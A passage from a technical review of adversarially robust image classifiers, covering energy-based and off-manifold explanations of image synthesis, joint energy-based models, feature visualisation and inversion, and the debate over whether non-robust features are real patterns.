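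The energy view does explain a detail of synthesis. Lowering the loss for a target class y moves the image along

−∇ₓL = −∇ₓE(x, y) + ∇ₓE(x)

The first term makes the image fit the label better, while the second raises the marginal energy, which makes the image less plausible under the model. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. Attacks that used this loss to push images toward a chosen wrong class raised the marginal energy. PGD attacks that only raised the loss on the correct class lowered the marginal energy, producing images that were more plausible under the model than real photographs.

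Synthesis also aims at a chosen class, so dropping the second term should help. Zhu and colleagues did get better-looking ships when they followed only the "ship" score, and Kaur and colleagues got more compelling pictures by raising the target class's score than by lowering the full loss.

Mirza and colleagues also examined the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The more robust the model, the less an attack changed the marginal energy. During adversarial training, the energies of real and attacked images at first stayed close together. When they later moved apart, the error rate on attacked test images rose. These results link robustness to smooth energy in many more models than a single contour plot, but the link is a correlation.

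A low, smooth region around real images gives the descent a good place to end. But it does not explain why the slope at a blurry seed, far from any photograph, points towards that region, or why following that slope adds fur instead of noise.

### The off-manifold account

Srinivas and colleagues start from the direction of the gradient. Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible images. Small changes along this surface (on-manifold) turn a photograph into another plausible photograph, while changes at right angles to it (off-manifold) add things that photographs do not contain, such as fine static.

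The gradient g at a photograph splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. For a small random change u, the output changes by about g·u. If u is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change in the output is σ²‖g‖². If only the off-manifold part of u is added, it is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing one by the other gives

(sensitivity to off-manifold noise) / (sensitivity to all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

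A classifier is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove this for very small noise. With larger noise, the result also depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

Unless something aligned the gradient with the manifold of natural images, the gradient would lie almost entirely off it. If the manifold had 1,000 dimensions at some photograph, a randomly oriented gradient in a space of 150,528 dimensions would have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold, so following the gradient would add noise.

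A toy case shows how robust training removes the off-manifold part. Suppose images have two pixels, and in every real image both pixels have the same value, t. The sign of t determines the class. A linear classifier with weights 5 and −3 gives a score of 5t − 3t = 2t. One with weights 1 and 1 also gives 2t, so the two agree on every real image.

| Weights (the gradient) | Off-manifold share of squared gradient | Distance from the image (1, 1) to a score of 0 | Image reached |
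|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −3) | 94% | 0.34 | (0.71, 1.18) |
| (1, 1) | 0% | 1.41 | (0, 0) |

Attacking the classifier with weights 5 and −3 takes a small change and produces an image with unequal pixels, which never occurs in the data. Attacking the classifier with weights 1 and 1 takes a change four times as large and produces a real image halfway between the classes. Removing the off-manifold part of the gradient makes the classifier more robust and its attacks look like the data.

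Training that penalises long gradients will produce the weights 1 and 1, because their squared length is 2 instead of 34 and the classification loss is the same. Srinivas and colleagues argue that deep networks behave similarly. Penalising the gradient discourages sensitivity equally in all directions, but the training images all lie on the manifold. A network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart, but the penalty can shrink its off-manifold sensitivity without reducing its accuracy on those images. They can prove this only for linear models and acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks.

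Their experiments support the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training, each at many strengths, and used an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) to estimate the manifold. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. At still higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

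Srinivas and colleagues then compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so this direction should make an image more natural. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. They found the same pattern on a 64 by 64 pixel version of ImageNet. The comparison is indirect, because they used an automatic measure of visual similarity and took the diffusion model as a stand-in for an ideal classifier. But it doesn't rely on judgement by eye, and the peak appeared with all three kinds of training on CIFAR-10.

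### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts are partly compatible, and Srinivas and colleagues themselves use the energy view to justify comparing a classifier's gradient with a diffusion model. But the accounts have different implications for extremely robust classifiers. If low, flat energy near real images mainly explains good pictures, as Zhu and colleagues hold, making it flatter should continue to help. On the off-manifold account, more robustness helps only until training begins to remove the on-manifold sensitivity needed to form the object.

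The peak at intermediate robustness favours the off-manifold account. Kaur and colleagues' pictures were still becoming more coherent at σ = 1.0, but that was the highest noise level they used, so a decline could begin above it. They also judged finished pictures, whereas Srinivas and colleagues measured single gradients, and the level of robustness that is best for one may not be best for the other.

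If a classifier had learned the energy of whole images, its gradient would improve everything in a picture, including background such as the sky behind a bird. By contrast, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that gives the true probability of each label, changes only the parts of the image that carry information about the label. They propose, without proof, that people find a gradient recognisable exactly when it has this property.

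To test whether robust networks come close to it, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This supports their view of what robust training does. Photographs are harder to test because, in a dataset with many classes, the background often carries information about the class. A gradient for "zebra" might then add grassland because grassland helps identify zebras.

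### Classifiers that also learn to generate

If a classifier's scores define an energy, training can aim directly at giving real images a low one. Grathwohl and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019 as the joint energy-based model (JEM). As Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, explain, a JEM maximises

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

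The first term is ordinary classification. Training on the second lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. The model generates these images by taking small steps that lower the energy and adding a little random noise at each step, a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

On CIFAR-10, the original JEM reached 92.9% accuracy and an FID of 38.4, but its training was unstable. Knopov (2026) repeated the experiment in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* and obtained nearly the same accuracy, 92.88%, with an FID of 44.46. All four of his runs, including two that replaced SGLD with a different sampling method, collapsed late in training, between epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs with a record of the collapse, the loss grew at least a thousandfold within one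 epoch and accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%. Knopov suspects that a single abnormal generated image set off each collapse, but he did not keep the records needed to confirm it.

Yin and colleagues replaced SGLD with PGD, without added noise. Their method, dual adversarial training, starts from photographs outside the dataset's classes and changes them to lower the marginal energy. It converts the energy of an image into a probability that the image is real, r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(E(x))), and minimises

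−log r(real image) − log(1 − r(generated image))

This is also the task of a GAN's discriminator, but here PGD on the same network replaces the separate generator. The method adds this loss to the ordinary adversarial training loss, so the network trains against two kinds of attack at once. Yin and colleagues note that this makes training stable, but as a result the energy indicates only which images are realistic, not how common each kind is.

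The network first goes through ordinary adversarial training and then learns both tasks together. These two training phases are unrelated to generating a picture in two stages, since a single network makes the whole picture. In the following results, the attacks have an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. "Steps" is the number of PGD steps used to generate images during training.

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
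|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | dual, 40 steps | 91.86% | 75.66% | 9.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | dual, 50 steps | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 62.83% | 34.44% | 15.97 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | dual, 15 steps | 57.88% | 34.84% | 6.64 |
| ImageNet, larger network | adversarial | 69.67% | 40.28% | 37.25 |
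| ImageNet, larger network | dual, 30 steps | 62.09% | 39.68% | 6.35 |
| ImageNet, larger network | dual, 65 steps | 54.77% | 34.14% | 5.39 |

On CIFAR-10, dual training with 40 steps cut the FID by two thirds while robustness stayed almost the same. On ImageNet, after ordinary adversarial training, the larger network was more accurate and more robust than ResNet-50, but its FID was more than twice as high. Robustness therefore helps to produce recognisable pictures but does not determine how good they are. The improvement from dual training supports the idea that a well-shaped energy matters apart from robustness. It may also fit the off-manifold account, since two equally robust networks could differ in how much of their gradient lies along the manifold. Measuring this in networks trained both ways would help to decide between the explanations.

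The best ImageNet FID, 5.39, is lower than the 6.95 that Yin and colleagues list for a version of BigGAN, but higher than the 3.60 of a 2022 diffusion model and the 1.73 of a more recent generator. It also came with a 15-percentage-point loss in accuracy. The comparison with BigGAN is not quite equal, because their method starts each picture from a real photograph of something else, whereas BigGAN starts from random numbers. A real photograph already has natural colours, textures and variety, which probably lowers the FID. This may partly explain why an ordinary robust ResNet-50 scores 15.97 here, while Santurkar and colleagues, who started from blurry Gaussian seeds, reported 36.0.

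### Human alignment between classifying and generating

JEMs also offer a way to test whether learning to generate makes a network's vision more like a person's. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 JEMs that differed in the weight on each of the two goals, from pure classification to pure generation. For each dataset, they kept the network design and training data the same. They then compared the models with people on six kinds of task:

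- judging which distorted image patches look alike
- judging how glossy a surface is
- being unsure about the same ambiguous images
- making the same mistakes on altered photographs
- classifying by shape when shape and texture conflict
- relying on the same parts of an image to recognise an object

On all six, the model most like people had learned to do both, often with about equal weight on each goal. The fact that no extreme model won is weak evidence, because if the weights made no difference and chance picked the best of 11 models each time, all six winners would fall between the extremes about 30% of the time. The clustering of the best models near the middle is stronger evidence.

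The result resembles the peak that Srinivas and colleagues found at intermediate robustness, but Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the balance between classification and generation rather than the strength of robust training. They also compared responses to images instead of judging generated pictures. For the ImageNet tasks, their JEMs worked on compressed codes from a pretrained autoencoder rather than on pixels, so some of the human-like behaviour may come from the autoencoder.

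One of their experiments does use the energy directly. Before classifying images whose shape and texture conflicted, they used SGLD to move each image towards lower energy. Without further training, the models then classified more of the images by shape, as people usually do.

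## What does feature visualisation show when the network is robust?

Class scores are only the last numbers that a classifier computes. Feature visualisation applies the same pixel optimisation to numbers further inside the network, to see what each of them responds to. In a ResNet-50, for example, R(x), the list from which the last layer computes the class scores, has 2,048 numbers. Researchers call this list the representation, and each number in it is the activation of one unit. If a unit responds to fur, a picture that raises its activation as far as possible ought to be furry. To find such a picture for unit i, a program starts from a seed x₀ and takes gradient steps on the pixels to solve

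maximise R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ over the change δ

Feature visualisation on a standard network usually produces noise, as optimising class scores does, because most of the gradient points off the manifold of natural images. Researchers therefore developed regularisers, which are extra rules or penalties that steer the optimisation towards natural-looking pictures.

### The usual regularisers

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form as

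maximise a(x) − λ·P(x)

where a(x) is the activation, P(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets its weight.

Many regularisers act on frequencies. Any image is a sum of striped waves of different widths, and the static in an unregularised picture consists mostly of very fine stripes, or high frequencies. A program can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture after every step. Both methods also remove real fine detail, including edges. A gentler method adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and amplifies the broad waves. Fine detail then appears only if many steps in a row push towards it.

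With jitter, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture by a small random amount before each step, so a pattern survives only if it raises the activation in every position. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues combined jitter with amplified low frequencies and got clear pictures from the networks of the time, but they needed about a dozen kinds of transformation. Fel and colleagues report that the combination fails on newer networks, however many transformations the program applies.

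A learned image prior works on large networks. It limits the search to images that a GAN or an autoencoder can produce, so every result looks fairly realistic. But if the picture shows a dog with a wet nose, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to wet noses or the generator simply puts them on dogs.

### Matching a whole representation

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried changing the network instead of the optimisation. They began with representation inversion, which changes an image until its activations match those of a target image. From a source image x₁ and a target x₂, they solved

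minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ over the change δ

With a standard ResNet-50, matching the source's R(x) to the target's barely changed the source. The two pictures ended up with nearly the same 2,048 activations but showed completely different things, so R(x) did not list the things that people see in a picture. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen and colleagues had already found a similar weakness. They built classifiers that they could run exactly backwards, and combined the class scores of one image with the rest of the information from another. This let them change an image's content without changing the classifier's output.

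Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 that they had trained adversarially with a budget of 3. This time, whichever source they started from, the picture came to resemble the target, with the right kind of object and roughly the right appearance. Even random noise worked as a source, though it failed with the standard network.

The main experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes. The robust network was 92.4% accurate on this dataset and 81.9% accurate under attack, compared with 98.0% and 4.7% for the standard network. Engstrom and colleagues obtained nearly identical pictures on the full ImageNet, where the robust network's accuracy was only 57.9%. Each inversion took 10,000 steps of size 1 with a synthesis budget of 1,000. This budget had no effect, because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart.

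The two-pixel toy case from the off-manifold account shows how this can happen. In every real image both pixels have the same value, and the "representation" is a single score. The source is (1, 1) and the target is (−1, −1), which scores −2 under both classifiers.

| Weights | Image that gradient descent reaches | Its score | Distance from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −3) | (0.41, 1.35) | −2 | 0.69 |
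| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2.83 |

Both searches match the score. The first ends at an image that still has two positive pixels, like the source, while the second recovers the target exactly.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the same contrast in the real networks. They limited how far the picture could move from its source, with budgets from 2 to 512, and recorded the remaining distance to the target's representation as a fraction of that representation's length. The standard network came close to the target within a small budget, while the robust one needed a budget far larger than the 3 used in training. They conclude that the effect goes beyond the local stability that adversarial training imposes. Parts of the target began to appear in the picture even under tight budgets, when the match was poor.

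Inversion also worked for images unlike the training data, such as kaleidoscope patterns and objects from outside the nine classes. The robust representation therefore contains more information than is needed to tell dogs from birds. Engstrom and colleagues also averaged the representations of two photographs and inverted the result. The robust network gave a plausible intermediate picture, whereas averaging the pixels gives a double exposure. With the standard network, the results looked much like the double exposures that the program had started from.

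### Single units without a regulariser

To visualise single units, Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps of size 1 from a seed image, either noise or a photograph, and used no regulariser. The standard network produced images that resembled the seed or contained abstract patterns. The robust network produced recognisable content, and the same unit added the same kind of content to different seeds. The paper labels one unit "insect legs" and another "long fish".

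A label like this could describe an accident of the optimisation, so the researchers also looked up the test photographs that activated each unit most and least. The most activating photographs contained the same features as the synthetic pictures. This check is useful because it does not depend on gradients, but the main example covers only two randomly chosen units, with three photographs at each extreme. The researchers named the features themselves, without asking other people to do so, and did not count how many of the 2,048 units had a clear meaning.

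Regularisers such as jitter and rotation improved the pictures from a standard VGG16, an older design that tends to give clear visualisations, but they remained much harder to interpret than those from the robust network. Olah and colleagues had likewise found little meaning in individual units at this layer of a standard network. Perhaps the meaning in a standard network is spread over combinations of units, in which case no regulariser could make a single unit's picture clear.

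Rohin Shah noted that jitter resembles robust training, because both select for patterns that survive small changes. He was therefore not surprised that robustness helps, but he found it very interesting that it made all the other regularisers unnecessary. He also thought the pictures looked worse than those in other papers.

### Similar pictures or similar meanings?

Shah distinguished two claims in this work. Adversarial training enforces the first, that a small change in pixels causes only a small change in the representation. Inversion suggests the converse, that images with similar representations also look similar. The converse does not follow from the first claim, because a network that gave every image the same representation would be perfectly stable, yet nobody could recover an image from that representation. Shah had also thought it possible that each feature would respond to two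 or more unrelated groups of images, but he accepted the evidence for the converse.

He was less convinced by the second claim, that the features mean what human features mean, partly because the "stripes" feature had also added stripes to the background in his own trial. A unit that detects striped texture anywhere in a picture would do this. People could easily recognise such a unit even if it wasn't the feature they have in mind when they call a zebra striped. Engstrom and colleagues had also picked the "stripes" unit by hand, so it was probably one of the clearer ones.

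A later test weakens even the claim that Shah accepted. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) tests whether people find two images similar when a network represents them almost identically. The result depended heavily on how the researchers searched for the pairs. On CIFAR-10, without a regulariser, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 matched human judgements much better than an Inception network did. The gap was much smaller with a regulariser that favours natural-looking images, and all models matched human judgements worst with an adversarial regulariser.

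In the toy case with weights (1, 1), the image (3, −5) also has a score of −2, though it looks nothing like the target. Plain gradient descent from a real image moves both pixels by the same amount, so it never reaches (3, −5), but a search for bad matches would. The converse therefore holds for the images that ordinary inversion tends to reach, but a robust network can still give very different images the same representation.

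### More information or better gradients?

Inversion with a standard network could fail because the representation has lost the information, or because the gradients guide the search poorly even though the information is still there. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* by training a second network to turn a classifier's outputs back into images. This decoder learns from pairs of outputs and photographs, so it does not need the classifier's gradients with respect to pixels.

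The decoder, a version of BigGAN that produced 64-by-64-pixel images, received only the class scores and random noise. Its discriminator evaluated both whether an image looked real and whether it matched the scores. A standard ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and a standard Inception network each had a separately trained decoder.

Even the standard networks' scores were enough to recover much of the colour, texture and background of a photograph, so a large part of the contrast that Engstrom and colleagues saw must come from the gradients. But the robust scores gave better reconstructions. Four people compared 64 pairs each, and in 76.5% of cases they judged the reconstruction from the robust network closer to the original. The robust ResNet's reconstructions were also closer as measured by LPIPS, a distance between images based on the internal features of a trained network (0.314, against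 0.376 for the standard ResNet).

When Teterwak and colleagues changed the decoder's random noise but kept the scores fixed, the images varied in details the scores did not determine, such as an animal's pose or whether it faced left or right. The images varied more for the standard network than for the robust one, which suggests that the standard network's scores determine less of the image. However, a decoder can add plausible details of its own, so a sharply drawn eye may not come from the scores.

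Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, used a simpler decoder, with the classifier's layers in reverse order. They inverted an inner layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compared the decoder with the gradient method of Engstrom and colleagues. In the results below, SSIM measures how well local structure matches the original, and higher is better.

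| AlexNet | Inversion method | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | gradient descent | 16.72 | 0.181 | 0.630 |
| Robust | decoder | 17.23 | 0.358 | 0.567 |
| Standard | decoder | 15.06 | 0.307 | 0.547 |

With the same kind of decoder, PSNR was about 2.2 dB higher for robust features than for standard ones, which corresponds to a squared error roughly 40% lower, but LPIPS was slightly better for the standard features. On VGG16, robust features did better on all three measures, and LPIPS fell from 0.327 to 0.225. On balance, the evidence suggests that robust features retain more of the image, but the advantage is much smaller than gradient inversion alone would suggest.

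More robustness did not always help. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet with attack budgets of 0, 0.5, 2, 3 and 4. SSIM rose from 0.20 to 0.30 at a budget of 2, then fell to 0.25 at 4, and LPIPS was also best at 2. PSNR kept rising, but very little beyond 2. (The paper prints these budgets divided by 255, which seems to be a mistake, because the attack's step size of 0.5 would then be far larger than the budgets.) Srinivas and colleagues found a similar peak at intermediate robustness in gradients. A decoder does not follow those gradients, so very strong robust training probably also removes information from the representation.

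### Clear pictures from standard networks

Robust training produces a different network, so pictures made from it cannot explain a standard network already in use. Fel and colleagues wanted clear pictures from standard networks without a learned generator. They first used the method of Olah and colleagues to make pictures from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and averaged the frequencies in them. The pictures had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs.

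Their remedy, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), makes this excess impossible. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is the strength of its stripes, and a phase, which sets where the stripes fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their averages over ImageNet, and the optimisation changes only the phases:

maximise over φ: E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ]

Here r is the list of fixed magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image. τ is a random crop with a little added noise, and E is the average over these. Shifting the waves is enough to draw an object, because edges form where many waves line up. People also recognise objects mainly by phase, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this as a reason for the same design.

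Fel and colleagues tested the method on two vision transformers and a ResNet, with 500 pictures for each. FID improved for all three, though only from 318 to 313 for the ResNet. FIDs from so few pictures are not comparable with those of the generators discussed earlier. Other classifiers also recognised the intended class more often. For example, VGG16 identified 90% of the ResNet's pictures, compared with 20% with the older method.

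The most direct evidence comes from a study in which 174 people chose which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would activate a unit more. Those who first saw MACO pictures made for that unit did significantly better than those who first saw pictures made by the older method. The older pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures.

MACO's natural-looking pictures activate a unit far less strongly than other pictures can. With cropping and noise, they reached an average class score of about 5 on one transformer. Without cropping and noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the FID worsened from 208 to 325. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing some features, including spurious ones, may require unnatural frequencies, which MACO rules out. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also finds MACO's constraint too tight when the optimisation starts from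 a real photograph. Even with the magnitudes taken from that photograph, the pictures were slightly noisier and had less contrast than with other methods.

Every one of these methods puts something into the picture that does not come from the unit:

| Method | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Frequency penalty or blur | smoothness, at the expense of fine detail |
| Jitter | a preference for patterns that survive shifts, turns and rescaling |
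| Learned image prior | shapes and textures that the generator learned from photographs |
| Learned decoders (Teterwak; Rojas-Gomez) | typical content that fills gaps in the representation |
| MACO | the average frequency magnitudes of ImageNet, plus the effects of cropping and noise |
| Gradient ascent on a robust network (Engstrom) | traces of the seed |

The last row looks best, and Engstrom and colleagues present their pictures as based entirely on the model. But they also describe adversarial training as a prior, since it makes the network ignore small changes that people ignore too. Human preference now shapes how the network is trained instead of how the picture is drawn. The picture is therefore a more faithful account of that network, but how much the network has in common with a standard one remains an open question.

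### Inversion as a diagnostic

Studying a robust network for its own sake avoids this last problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) uses inversion for this purpose. In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce a robust teacher's output probabilities on attacked images. Oddly, a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student.

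Lee and Chung suspected that some training images are too hard for the student. For each network design, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts per method. With ResNet-18, all 60 models misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack, and all 60 correctly classified another 21,899. They called these groups "unlearnable" and "learnable". A larger network had only 1,559 unlearnable images, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the image.

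Lee and Chung then attacked images from both groups and inverted the ResNet-18's representations, starting from random noise and taking 5,000 steps. The reconstructions of learnable images had clear shapes, while those of unlearnable images were noise or distorted fragments. Lee and Chung conclude that the student cannot extract robust features from the unlearnable images.

Teterwak and colleagues, by contrast, studied ordinary errors and found that their decoder reconstructed misclassified ImageNet photographs about as well as correctly classified ones. They attributed the errors to the position of the network's class boundaries. The two findings may be compatible, because the images that all 60 models get wrong are unusually hard, and Lee and Chung inverted attacked versions of them. But gradient inversion can also fail when the information is present, as it does with standard networks.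 Training a decoder on the same ResNet-18 would show whether the network really retains so little information about the unlearnable images.

Lee and Chung have other evidence for their explanation. When they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and retrained a ResNet-18, its robustness on test images followed almost the same course as with the correct labels. The network was evidently memorising these images without learning anything useful from them. A teacher that is confident about such images encourages memorising. The most robust of four teachers, with 73.7% accuracy under attack, produced a student with 44.4%. The least robust, with 56.9%, was much less certain about the unlearnable images, and its student reached 55.5%.

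## Are non-robust features real patterns, and can anyone see them?

Optimising an image with a standard classifier usually produces what looks like noise. The noise could be an accident of one network's weights, or it could contain patterns that occur in real photographs and help predict their labels. Ilyas and colleagues hold the second view and tested it by changing the training images but not the training method.

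### Rebuilding a dataset from one network's features

They first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 by representation inversion, using a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training photograph x, they picked another training photograph at random as the seed and changed it in 1,000 steps of size 0.1 to make its representation match that of x. They gave the result the label of x. Because the seed was random, whatever remained of it could not help to predict the label on average, so everything that could help came from the robust network's features.

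As a control, they built another dataset in the same way from a standard network. Inversion with a standard network barely changes the seed, so these images mostly looked like their seeds and appeared to have the wrong labels. They then trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Training images | Training | Accuracy | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
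|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a network with some resistance to attack, though far less than adversarial training gives. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. Part of the gap arises because the network was trained on rebuilt images but tested on ordinary photographs. At an attack budget of 0.25, such a network was about 62% accurate on new images rebuilt in the same way, but only 48% on ordinary photographs.

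A network trained on the non-robust dataset, whose images looked mislabelled, classified ordinary photographs with 87.68% accuracy. The result held when this network had a different design from the one used to make the images, so the images did not merely encode that network's weights.

### Learning from adversarial examples

Inversion doesn't limit how much an image can change, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran an experiment with a strict limit. For each photograph, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD, keeping the total change within an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, until a standard classifier assigned the image to that class. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label. The change averages about two brightness levels out of 255, so a cat relabeled "deer" still looks like an ordinary cat to a person.

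In one version they chose each target at random. In the other they always moved to the next class in the list, so every cat became "deer" and every dog became "frog". They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3. New networks trained on the altered images then classified ordinary test photographs:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
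| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the harder test, because a network that learned from what people can see in the training images would give wrong answers on the test set, such as calling every cat a deer. The network trained on these images gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it relied more on the faint changes than on the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust classifier to make the changes, the result reversed, with 5.8% for the true label and 65.5% for the shifted one.

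They also linked these patterns to how adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained five network designs on the next-class images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. We would expect this if different networks pick up the same faint patterns from the same photographs.

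### Leakage, copying and bugs

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published other researchers' comments on these experiments, along with replies. Three of the comments offered other interpretations of the results.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that random targets can let a network learn from robust features, and called this robust feature leakage. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label. The attack then moves it 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a weak correlation. From this, a network can learn to tell cats from dogs by a visible feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this does happen and was one reason for the next-class version. There, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9, so the visible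 feature still indicates a cat, contrary to the label.

The original paper gives a rough idea of the size of the leak. When Ilyas and colleagues made the random-target changes with a robust classifier, which should add few non-robust features, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy. Leakage could therefore explain some of the 63.3%, but it cannot explain the 43.7% in the next-class version.

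Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the old one. He showed that networks can learn from images with wrong labels even without adversarial changes. For example, a mediocre classifier might label a horse on grass as a "frog" because of the green background. A new network trained on such labels learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real ones. Engstrom and colleagues answer that they had this kind of copying in mind, since the new network can only do well on new photographs if the copied features are useful there. Wallace's experiments show that learning from wrong labels is a general effect, but they don't show that the features are unreal.

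Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them with the attacker's labels failed to learn to classify ordinary photographs. He also built an artificial dataset on which standard networks stayed robust unless the labels contained errors or the networks overfitted. Some adversarial examples are therefore just faults of a particular network, or "bugs". Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that useful features explain every adversarial example. They add that Nakkiran's result also counts against the idea that their own new network learned merely by copying the old network's outputs, because his images matched the old network's outputs as well as theirs did, yet training on them failed.

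After this exchange, the remaining claim is narrower than the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests. Standard attacks such as PGD change features that help classify real photographs, but an image can also fool a network without containing any such features.

### Goh's attempt to exhibit one

None of these experiments isolates a single non-robust feature that someone could look at. In another comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, searched for one where the mathematics is simple, among linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. A linear feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, a·x, divided by its standard deviation s. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, its usefulness under attack is exactly

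E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖₂ / s

The fraction is large when the images vary little along the pattern a, because a small change then looks large in comparison.

Goh started with the singular vectors of the images, which are patterns that vary independently of one another across the dataset. The fine-grained patterns were less robust than the broad ones, but also less useful. No single pattern was both useful and clearly non-robust, but Goh found two ways to combine patterns into a feature that was.

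One approach was to add up many fragile patterns, giving each the sign that agrees with the label. Each pattern predicts very little on its own, but together they predict well, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues with its thousands of weak features. Goh considers this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues meant by non-robust features.

The other was to contaminate a good feature with a useless one. Suppose x₁ is the large feature from the earlier worked example, with a usefulness of 0.70, and x₃ is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature x₁ + 20·x₃, after scaling, still has a usefulness of 0.69. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.1, its usefulness falls to −1.28, because the attacker can shift x₃ by ten times its standard deviation. The combined feature meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though all of its usefulness comes from x₁ and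 all of its fragility from x₃.

The definition therefore admits features it was not meant to cover, but the next-class experiment rules them out as an explanation. An attack on x₁ + 20·x₃ would mostly change the noise and leave x₁ attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on the result would fail on ordinary photographs. Goh regards a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem. His search also gives a reason why a useful non-robust feature is hard to show, since none of its parts is worth looking at alone if it is a sum of hundreds of weak patterns.

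### Small parts of visible things?

A faint pattern could still belong to something people recognise. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) contrast two kinds of non-robust feature. The first kind might respond to an artefact of the dataset that is unrelated to the object. The second might respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which looks meaningless by itself but goes along with the shape of the dog. They describe the second kind as entangled with robust features.

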